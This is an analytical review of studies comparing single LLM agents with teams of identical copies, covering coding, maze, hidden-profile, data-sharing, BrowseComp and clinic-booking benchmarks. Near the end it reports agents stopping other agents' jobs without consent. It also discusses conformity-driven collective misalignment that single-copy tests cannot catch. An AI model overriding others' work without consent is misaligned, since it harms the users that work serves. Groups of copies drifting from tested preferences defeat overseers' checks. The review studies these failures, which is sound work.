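For n agents with an error rate of p and a checker that catches a share c of errors, the formula is:

A = [1 − (1 − (1 − c)p)ⁿ] / p

The probability that at least one of several errors occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so A cannot exceed n(1 − c). For five unchecked agents, the limit is 5. Errors that spread from one agent to the next do not raise this limit, because the first error has already made the result wrong.

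The example assumes that each agent fails 5% of the time, however small its assignment. If the five assignments were parts of one job and a single agent had to do them all, that agent would also fail 22.6% of the time, so A would be 1 and dividing the job would not by itself have multiplied errors. A team's extra failures come from mistakes that the division itself creates, like the mismatch between fractions and percentages in the discount job, or from combining several answers to the same question when any one of them can spoil the result.

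The quality of the checker matters as much as the number of agents, and a copy may be a poor checker if it misses the same errors as the workers. If the checker in the example caught only 40% of the errors, the team would fail 14.1% of the time, and A would be 2.8.

### Why 17.2 is not a failure rate

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. In the simple model above, a team of three agents fails at most three times as often as one agent. Even without that model, the ratio could be at most 1.87, because single agents in the study failed on 53.4% of tasks and no team can fail on more than 100%.

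The figure of 17.2 measures what Kim and colleagues call trace-level amplification. They define this as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures, and estimate it from the tokens in the traces. Such a measure could count one early mistake many times if later steps repeat it or build on it, so values above 10 are possible. But they give no formula, and the definition fits independent teams badly, because agents in those teams exchange no messages and the paper records a coordination failure rate of zero for them. Independent teams also took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so 17.2 cannot be the ratio of total work.

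On the ordinary definition, Kim and colleagues report values of about 1.1 to 1.3, while the average success rates in the table imply values between 0.98 and 1.18. In their separate count of factual errors, teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents, and independent teams made 4.6% more. Independent teams are the worst at containing mistakes on all of these measures, but whether a team with checks is better or worse than one agent depends on the measure.

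The regression provides little support for amplification as a cause of failure. With the other terms included, amplification has no detectable link to success (coefficient 0.014, p = 0.658). The term that multiplies amplification by the single agent's success rate has a p-value of 0.022, but it is not significant after correction for the 19 terms tested.

These results also do not rule out the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues gave each layout one value each for amplification, overhead and efficiency, and used those values on every benchmark. With only five layouts, the regression has very little information for separating the effects of these measures.

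The types of error are more informative about communication between copies. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents with different versions of the facts occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues attribute the hybrid rate to the complexity of the arrangement. The rate at which agents left out something already established was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% under an orchestrator, so a second reader sometimes recovers context that an agent working alone would have dropped.

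### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026) set a more explicit limit in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by capping thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before its final answer. They divided a team's allowance among its members. The questions were multi-hop, meaning that each answer depended on a chain of several facts.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Since M comes from C, it cannot contain any information about Y that C lacks. In the notation of information theory:

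I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This rule is the data processing inequality, where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. An agent that has C could write the same messages to itself and answer from them using the team's method, so its best achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

In the discount job, once subagent A leaves the units out of its report, the orchestrator cannot recover them from it. Identical weights do not help, because the inequality holds for any sender and receiver.

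The proof compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M. Real models often miss relevant facts in long texts, so a good summary can be more useful to them than the original. The proof also assumes that one agent can have all of C, so it does not apply when team members each collect information that a single agent would not have time or room to read.

Tran and Kiela tested five team designs on four models against a single agent. The averages over all models and both sets of questions were:

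| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Steps in sequence | Debate | Different roles in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the teams led, but Tran and Kiela disregard this result because the models produced no useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by three to four points. At 10,000, it kept its lead over the sequential team, which worked through the question in steps, but debate and parallel roles had almost caught up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, some teams were slightly ahead. On one set of questions at the highest limit, debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The paper's title is therefore accurate for sequential teams but too strong for the others.

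Neither the single agent nor the team had to use all the tokens the limit allowed. In a closer analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a 1,000-token limit, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. That makes the single agent's lead more impressive, though Tran and Kiela warn that their token counts for Gemini are approximate.

Of 1,175 questions in the same analysis, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and sometimes strayed from the question. The single agent stayed closer to the question's wording but sometimes explored too little.

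Tran and Kiela then damaged the text that the agents read, to test the prediction that a team gains an advantage when a single agent cannot use its context well. The single agent still did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, a change that is closer to what happens in a long project. The test used one small model, so the point at which a team becomes worthwhile could be very different for other models.

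### One agent in every role

If all the agents in a team are copies, one agent can play all their roles in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) tested this by running multi-agent workflows as one long conversation, in which the software changed the agent's instructions whenever the next role began.

One agent playing every role provably gives the same results as a team of copies if each role reads the same text and the random choices match, because the weights are the same. A team of copies can therefore differ from one agent only in what each copy reads at each step and in how many copies can work at once.

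In practice the single agent usually read more text, because it kept the whole conversation. With GPT-4o mini, an older small model, it matched or slightly beat the team on all six main benchmarks when it ran workflows that Xu and colleagues had designed with a single agent in mind. With workflows from another method, AFlow, it scored lower than the team on four of the six, by up to 3.7 points. Keeping everything in one context is therefore not always an advantage, because text from earlier roles can distract later ones.

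The single agent was usually cheaper too. A model can store its internal calculations for text it has read and reuse them at the next step, whereas separate agents reading the same text have to repeat them. Using a single agent to run an AFlow workflow cut its estimated cost on one set of questions from $1.44 to $0.53. These savings are partly theoretical, because Xu and colleagues had to simulate the reuse for GPT-4o mini. When they measured a small open model directly, the single agent took about as long as the team.

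*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) later compared a single agent with a team with separate roles, using equal numbers of model calls. Both improved through repeated trial runs. The single agent's score rose by 0.097 and the team's by 0.112, a difference of 0.015 that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times the computation, the team only tied the single agent, at 0.739 each. Any advantage of the team on those tasks was too small to detect, though this does not prove that the two are equally good.

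### Longer tasks on which teams win

The evidence for teams comes mostly from open-ended engineering work, where agents can keep improving a result for hours. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a solo agent with a team, both using Claude Opus 5.5. Each started from the same code for a specialised AI chip and spent $300. The solo agent improved the code's performance by a factor of 1.65 and the team by a factor of 2.13.

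In a second test, the solo agent and the team each tried to speed up software that runs a language model on Mac computers. After each had spent $200, their results were close. The solo agent was ahead on the workload it had been tuning for, and the team was ahead on two others that neither had used for tuning. Most of the solo agent's late changes were small adjustments that helped mainly with the first workload. The team may have avoided this by trying a wider range of ideas, but two tests are not enough to establish a general advantage.

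*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) bears more directly on copies. It compares the result from a team of communicating agents with the best result from an equal number of agents working alone. Every agent runs on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, for up to 12 hours, so the two sides differ in whether the copies work together. If communication only wasted effort, the isolated agents would do better.

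Teams often did better than isolated agents, and as the total number of agents grew, the best team size either stayed the same or increased. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, twenty teams of five did no better than isolated agents, but two teams of 50 both scored 100. One exception was a task that involved inferring underground structure from gravity measurements, where four smaller team sizes scored within three points of each other and a single team of 100 did much worse. A large team can settle on one poor approach, whereas isolated agents have many separate chances to find a good one.

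These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that copies hinder each other. They fit better with the pattern seen in finance and PlanCraft, that working together helps when there are many things to try or look up and does more harm than good when each step depends on the last. Hours of engineering work offer more things to try or look up than a short question does.

Equal-cost tests also leave out speed, one of the main reasons to use many copies. In the Mac test, the solo agent and the team each had a limit of $1,000 and 20 hours. The solo agent spent only $200 before time ran out. The team spent $509, kept finding improvements, and finished with faster software on every workload. Claims about the advantages of copies usually concern an AI with far more computing power than a single agent could use in the time available. For such an AI, the fair comparison would hold time fixed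 and let the cost rise.

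## Experiments in which agents depend on each other's knowledge or work

When a team and a single agent are given equal resources, the team can lose because the task was not worth dividing. In other experiments the agents depend on each other, either because each has information the others lack or because their separate pieces of work have to fit together. The agents share an aim and gain nothing by holding back, so their failures are mainly evidence about the third and fourth parts of the copy claim, easy communication and mutual trust. The usual baseline is a single agent that has all the information or does all the work.

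### Two features for one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same open-source program. Its 652 tasks cover 12 software libraries. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that all the features in a set could work together. In 77% of tasks, however, the reference solutions for the two features conflict because they change the same code.

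Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on a separate copy of the code, but could message the other at any time. Software then merged the two versions and ran the tests for both features, and the pair succeeded only if every test passed. In the baseline, one agent wrote both features. The two agents in each pair were copies of the same model.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two copies, one feature each | Share of successes lost |
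|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts of successful tasks. Calculated the same way, the loss across all five models is 46%. Khatua and colleagues report a loss of 30% in their abstract, around 50% for the leading models, and 41% in an analysis that weights each difficulty level equally. Each agent had its own limit of 100 actions, so a pair could take up to twice as many actions as the single agent, but pairs still did worse.

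The agents spent as many as a fifth of their steps on messages. With an ordinary merge, the messages raised average success from 8.6% to 10.7%, and GPT-5's from 13.9% to 20.4%. The researchers also tried keeping both agents' edits wherever they clashed, and then had a small model repair any remaining conflicts. After these steps, success averaged 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without, because the messages had mostly prevented clashes that software could fix afterwards.

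One failure closely resembles the discount job. Two agents had to extend a function that groups the items in a list. The first was adding an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. The first agent correctly made the function ignore case by default. The second reported the opposite default, and neither agent noticed the contradiction. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate well on where to make changes but poorly on what the changes should do.

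The instructions probably encouraged the agents to talk mostly about line numbers. The researchers told them to prevent merge conflicts and agree on exact line ranges, but gave no similar advice about default values or how the features should behave. They had added the advice on lines because agents in earlier trials kept overwriting each other, and they report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains. Even so, the agents' focus on line numbers is weak evidence of what copies would discuss without such instructions.

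The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of the runs, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents failed to share needed information or answer each other's questions. Most of these failures happened after a message had arrived, so a better communication channel would not have prevented them. They count more against the fourth part of the copy claim, because the copies could not rely on each other's promises and did not take each other's plans into account.

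Khatua and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers train models to look for evidence before they believe a claim, but an agent in a separate workspace cannot inspect its partner's code. Nobody has tested this explanation. The researchers also chose to separate the agents, and copies that could open each other's files and test the combined program would need to trust each other less. Some pairs succeeded without this access. The rate of merge conflicts was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise, and successful pairs tended to confirm explicitly who would do what.

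### A maze on two incomplete maps

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested communication on a much simpler task. Two agents each received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, but together the two maps showed every cell. The agents had to agree on every move and could describe the maze however they liked, in up to 50 turns. For the baseline, a single agent received both incomplete maps.

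The main score is (a − b) / a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the route is eight steps long and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75.

Most of the 32 models could solve or partly solve the mazes alone, but almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves, by widely varying amounts. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, and Davidson and colleagues attribute their few failures to the scoring software. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88, and pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55. Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini, which could solve mazes alone, scored 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of runs.

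In one conversation, two copies of Grok-3, a model from xAI, misunderstood each other because the first gave positions as (row, column) without saying so and the second read them as (column, row). The mistake was not immediately apparent because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems. Identical weights did not give the copies a common convention because both readings are reasonable, and each copy settled on one in its own context.

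The stronger models avoided this by defining their terms at the start. In the example from Davidson and colleagues, o3 opens by setting out a coordinate system, stating where the agents are and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explains the symbols on its map but not how it will describe positions. Across 53 pairings, a score for this groundwork correlated with success at 0.69. That could be because more capable models both do more groundwork and navigate better, but a further experiment suggests that the groundwork itself matters. Two copies of a weaker model did substantially better together when o3 wrote the opening message for one of them. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it couldn't simply have supplied the route.

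Some low scores may reflect the test's design. The instructions told the agents that the game was timed and urged them to hurry, which gave them little reason to do careful groundwork. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up and explored separately, which the rules arguably allowed but the scoring software could not handle. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) uses the same kind of split-map maze, but its prompt is clearer on this point. It tells the agents that they already have enough information between them and do not need to explore.

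### Facts that nobody mentions

In the maze, the agents could see that cells were missing from their maps. The situation is harder when agents don't know that anything is missing. Psychologists study this in human groups with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everybody has favour a wrong answer and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

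In one of their tasks, a group must choose where to evacuate people. A version shortened from four agents to three works like this. All three agents know that West City has hotels stocked with supplies and is across a bridge. They know that East Town has shelter and volunteers and is on the other side of a tunnel. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, though there is also a road. Each agent then has one fact of its own:

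- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3 knows that a burning truck has blocked the tunnel.

On the shared facts, West City looks best and North Hill looks worst. Agent 1 sees that the bridge is still above water. Agent 2 knows about the dam but has no reason to think the river is already high. Agent 3 has ruled out East Town, which makes West City look even better. Agent 1 proposes West City because of the hotels, Agent 2 agrees and mentions the supplies, and Agent 3 agrees too. The agents have only repeated what they all already knew, but they take their agreement as a sign that the choice is sound. Water released from the dam will flood the bridge, and North Hill is the only safe choice. Sharing the facts about the river and the dam would have ruled out West City.

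Li and colleagues tested groups of three or four copies of each of 15 models. The groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 nano's results. The researchers conclude that neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicts how well its copies pool information. But at least one of the GPT-5 configurations ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are weaker evidence of what that model's copies could do with more reasoning.

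In a further test on 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent state all its facts in the first round. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The problem was therefore in sharing the facts, since the copies combined them well once someone had stated them. Asking the agents to share was less effective than forcing them to. On three tasks where ordinary groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3%, telling the agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

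A short procedure worked much better. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% for three models, even though nobody told the agents that their facts differed. The gain would probably be smaller on other tasks, because ordinary groups did unusually badly on these 18. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full set of 65.

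This failure looks much less fundamental than a reader might infer from the 30.1% figure, because the agents' designers can copy the procedure into every agent's instructions with almost no effort. But stating every fact is practical only when there are few facts. A copy that has spent a day reading code knows thousands of things its partners do not, and it has to judge which of those things matter to its partners' work, which it cannot see.

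### When the facts do arrive

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents share enough information but fail to combine it. Each of their 30 tasks divides a data problem among 2 to 100 copies of one model, and every copy must end up with the complete answer. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a collection, each agent can work on its own share and send in a result. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list spread across the team, any agent may need data from any other.

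DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. Dividing the data caused much of the difficulty. Even a team of two copies of GPT-OSS-120B had a success rate 15% to 49% lower than that of a single agent that could read all the data.

The evidence that agents fail at combining information comes largely from a score for partly correct answers. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88.0% on this score but had a success rate of only 62.0%. Liu and colleagues infer from this that the agents had nearly all the information they needed. However, the score measures how close the answers were, not how much information the agents had received. If 20 agents count how often a word occurs and one report goes missing, the total will be slightly wrong even if every agent adds correctly. Better evidence for their inference is that agents using shared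 files transferred about as much information as agents that broadcast messages to everyone, yet usually succeeded less often.

Both diagnoses can be right, since four sentences about a flood are easier to combine than numbers from 50 lists. The HiddenBench result is better supported because the researchers changed what the agents shared and accuracy rose, while Liu and colleagues measured only the outcome. Ordinary distributed software handles Liu and colleagues' tasks well, so capable copies might do better to write a program than to pass numbers around in conversation.

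A team can also hear the right answer and fail to act on it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) is named for this problem, and it cites research by Stasser and colleagues on the value of knowing who knows what in human groups. Teams also failed to act on correct minority answers in the debates that Pitre and colleagues audited. Copies have the same skills, so an expert among them would be whichever copy had read the relevant material, and the others would have to recognise this from its messages.

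### What happens as groups grow

Larger groups did worse in all three tests that varied group size. Khatua and colleagues increased the number of coding agents from two to three to four on a sample of 46 tasks, and the success rate fell from 68.6% to 46.5% to 30.0%. Some decline would be expected if each new agent added another feature that had to work. If each agent independently succeeded 82.8% of the time, two agents would both succeed 68.6% of the time, three 56.8%, and four 47.1%. The actual rates for three and four agents were lower, which suggests that additional agents also interfered with one another, though 46 tasks from three sets is a small sample from which to infer a trend.

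In HiddenBench, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But the larger groups worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each group size above four. In Silo-Bench, the success rate on the simplest tasks was still above 40% with 100 agents, but on the hardest tasks it was zero with 50 or more. The agents also sent relatively fewer messages to each other as the groups grew, although the hardest tasks required more.

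In Silo-Bench the amount of data grew with the number of agents, and in hidden-profile tasks a larger group generally has more scattered facts to bring together. These results therefore show that a job becomes harder when its information is spread more widely, not that adding a copy to a fixed job makes the team worse. The Qwen teams described earlier could benefit from extra members on fixed engineering jobs.

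Group size can also change which option a group settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied agents playing a simple coordination game and found that interaction could amplify individual agents' biases, create biases that no individual had, or override the preference a model showed on its own. The effect of group size was non-linear and differed between models, so a trend seen in small groups may not continue in large ones.

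*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a steadier pattern for three models in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's pull on each agent stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. According to the paper, large groups are at least as likely as groups of 50 to end up with a collective opinion that conflicts with the model's own.

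These two studies are relevant to the first part of the copy claim, that copies share goals. Conformity helps copies agree, so in that sense they coordinate very well. But Shulman's scheme relies on testing one saved state and then trusting every copy made from it. If a group can adopt a preference that no member has alone, tests on a single copy cannot show what a thousand copies will pursue together. The opinions and games in these studies are simple, and nobody has shown that a group of copies would abandon an important goal in the same way.

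### Human groups on the same tasks

Only one of these studies, by Li and colleagues, reports a direct comparison with people. They gave three of their hidden-profile tasks to human groups and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| Correct answers | Humans | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| With scattered facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| With scattered facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
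| With all the facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The agents did better than the people when they had all the facts, but worse when they had to get them from each other. Discussion gave the human groups about 54% of the improvement that complete information would have brought, and the GPT-4.1 groups about 31%. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 59% on the full benchmark. It answered a different set of questions, so this does not show that its copies pool facts better than people do, but it makes it doubtful that people are generally better at this.

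Human groups also have a long record of this failure. *Consilience* (2026) summarises Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of hidden-profile experiments, which found that groups talked much more about facts that all members had than about those that only one member had. They were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. This matters because the claim about copies compares them with people, and copies could have a good deal of friction and still have less than people do.

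The coding and maze experiments include no such comparison. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, unlike their agents, typically become more productive when they add members, but the researchers tested no human programmers. Two people might also have done worse than one if they could not see each other's code, had no shared manager and could not test the merged program. Davidson and colleagues took the idea of the maze from studies of human conversation, but they tested only pairs of AIs.

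### Copies and mixed pairs

If identical weights make coordination easier, pairs of copies should do better than pairs of different models, once the models' abilities are taken into account. The coding, hidden-fact and data-sharing results all come from teams of copies, but Davidson and colleagues also paired different models in the maze experiment, so its results can be used to test this.

Their published scores allow a rough check of whether being copies helps. Suppose two models score 0.9 and 0.5 when each works with its own copy. If only the partners' ability mattered, a mixed pair might score about 0.7, the midpoint. If being copies helped, mixed pairs would generally score below the midpoint. The table gives six of the 33 mixed pairings, with each score averaged over both speaking orders.

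| Mixed pair | Score | Midpoint of the two models' scores with their own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and Grok-3 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 mini and o3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.29 | 0.40 |

About half of the 33 pairings scored above the midpoint and about half below, with an average difference of 0.01 in favour of the mixed pairs. The difference disappears without Claude Sonnet 4, whose score with its own copy the software probably understated. These figures show no large general advantage for copies. Such an advantage should be visible even though the midpoint is a crude standard and many of the individual scores have margins of error of 0.05 to 0.10.

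Copies did agree more readily, with odds of any disagreement 40% lower than for comparable mixed pairs. If mixed pairs disagreed in half of their runs, copies would disagree in about 38%. This fits the idea that copies interpret situations similarly, but agreement was not always useful. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck repeatedly sending each other requests to confirm the previous move. Grok-3 mini, one of the best partners for other models, challenged moves it judged to be wrong.

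Who spoke first could matter more than whether the partners were copies. With GPT-4.1 mini, o3 scored 0.77 when it opened the conversation but 0.62 when it replied, because it then tended to imitate the weaker model's style. Some models also showed signs of working better with models from their own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1 but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Davidson and colleagues describe this as a possible affinity, though Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the better of the two partners in the maze.

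The earlier results on mixed teams, from Kim and colleagues and from Pitre and colleagues, are too thin and inconsistent to settle the question.

Results on the hidden-profile tasks are some evidence that instructions can make copies differ in useful ways. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent, the group's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%, so dissent helps only when a group would otherwise agree too soon.

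On present evidence, copies do not reliably coordinate better than different models of similar ability. The wide range of results among copies also supports this conclusion. Two GPT-5 agents almost always got through the maze and two GPT-4.1 mini agents almost never did, although the agents in each pair had identical weights. The difference came from how well each model solved mazes and explained itself to a partner.

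## Tests on newer models and on models trained for teamwork

Most of the experiments described so far used models from 2024 and 2025. If newer models have stopped losing information and overwriting each other's work, the older failures are weak evidence about future copies. A fair test should score both a single agent and a team on the same tasks for each generation of models, because a team's score also rises when its members get better individually.

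Even then, the answer can depend on how the team's advantage is measured. Suppose one agent solves 80% of a set of tasks and a team solves 85%. A later model solves 90% alone, and a team of its copies solves 92.5%. The team's lead has fallen from 5 points to 2.5, but in both generations the team fails on three-quarters as many tasks as the single agent, so error amplification stays at 0.75. Error amplification falls if teams improve faster than single agents, stays level if both improve at the same rate, and rises towards 1 if a stronger single agent leaves less for a team to add.

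### Search scores in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and performance report published with the model, compares single agents with teams on BrowseComp, which tests agents on finding obscure facts on the open web. Anthropic had made similar comparisons for Opus 4.8 and also published a pair of scores for Opus 4.6. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from two sites that collect benchmark results. LLM Reference lists the single agent at 90.4%, and Steel lists Sol Ultra, the multi-agent version, at 92.2%.

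| Model | Team | One agent | Team's score | Lead in points | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Multi-agent system | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Five equal agents | 84.3% | 85.4% | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Orchestrator and subagents | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ten equal agents | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol Ultra | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 | 0.81 |

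The best Claude teams' leads of 2.8, 4.2 and 3.1 points over the single agent could all reflect the same underlying advantage. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each lead would have a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points if the two scores in each row were independent samples. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the single agent gained more points than the best team (6.2 against 5.1), but its failures fell by a smaller percentage (39% against 44%), and neither difference is large enough to mean much.

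Small scoring choices also matter at this scale. After the Opus 4.6 tests, Anthropic found more cases where agents had come across leaked answers. It marked three of the single agent's answers wrong, but reran the team on its eleven affected questions, and the team got eight right. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the team's lead would have been about 2.2 points.

The tests also differed from model to model. Before testing Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the list of blocked websites and the way agents shorten long histories. The Opus 5 scores come from a pre-release configuration, and Anthropic warns that they are useful for comparing one agent with a team but not as absolute scores. The teams had different layouts and sizes too.

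The gains in time are much larger. Five copies of Opus 4.8 took a fifth as long as one agent, and five copies of Opus 5 were 5.6 times as fast as one. The Opus 5 speed-up could exceed the number of agents because Anthropic let the single agent use ten million tokens and each team member only one million, so no member could work for nearly as long. Ten copies were hardly faster than five, at 5.9 times the speed of one agent. The faster teams cost more. All these times are calculated from token counts and tool use.

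The effect was smaller on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Three copies of Opus 4.8 reached an average score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, and five copies of Opus 5 did so 2.2 times as fast. Because the Opus 5 team was larger, its greater speedup is not evidence that Opus 5's copies work together better.

### When the newest models get in each other's way

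BrowseComp suits teams because several agents can search at once without disturbing each other. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests conflicts between agents that operate computers, and includes two pairs of older and newer models. The pass rate rose from 22.8% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 25.2% with Opus 5, and from 24.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 28.7% with GPT-6 Astra. The Claude gain could be chance, since each score has a margin of error of nearly two points. Letting Opus 5 think more raised its pass rate only from 23.5% at the lowest setting to 25.2% at the highest, which cost 42% more.

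These scores have no single-agent baseline, so they don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from working together. Anthropic lists computer use among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8, so the ability to handle conflicts may be improving more slowly than individual skill. However, Anthropic measured computer use on different tasks.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) does provide a baseline, though not for older versions of the same models. In one of its environments, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To succeed, an agent must move a routine appointment to another time and book the urgent patient before a deadline. Either one agent handles every call, or a team of 17 to 52 agents handles one caller each. The table covers the scenarios in which the facts about a patient's urgency arrive over several calls.

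| Model | One agent for all callers | Team, one agent per caller | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 25% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best single agent, lost the most when its copies had to share the work. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, its team scored 92.8% and its single agent 96.8%, so most of its loss came from facts being scattered across calls. By contrast, in 57% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed a patient with scattered facts, the agent responsible had all the facts by its last action but still did not make the booking.

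Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often when agents could message each other (69.5% of cases) than when they could not (81.0%). Agents that could not message each other still had access to shared patient notes and the calendar, which may work better than conversation for this job.

Much of the loss disappeared after the researchers wrote better instructions. These told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information that came through another caller, and to finish booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, and Sonnet 5 teams from 65.3% to 91.8%. The single agents scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but apparently without the new instructions, so the teams' lead is not a fair measure of the value of teamwork.

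The agents in *Worse Together* also serve different users, so the study is relevant to shared goals. In another environment, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for one agent acting for everyone. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Identical weights do not prevent copies from working against each other when they are told to serve different people.

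But this interference was not the main reason for the low scores, since runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Larger teams did badly partly because many agents did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent told to prioritize the most valuable work raised the scores of Claude teams of four and eight above the single agent's.

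Newer models are not steadily more cooperative when their interests differ, either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in economic games, where average cooperation scores fell from 50.3 for GPT-4o mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5.4 scored 48.4, up from GPT-5.3's 23.0, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both scored about 71. A model can score low because it pursues its own interests, so these results concern motives rather than the ability to work together.

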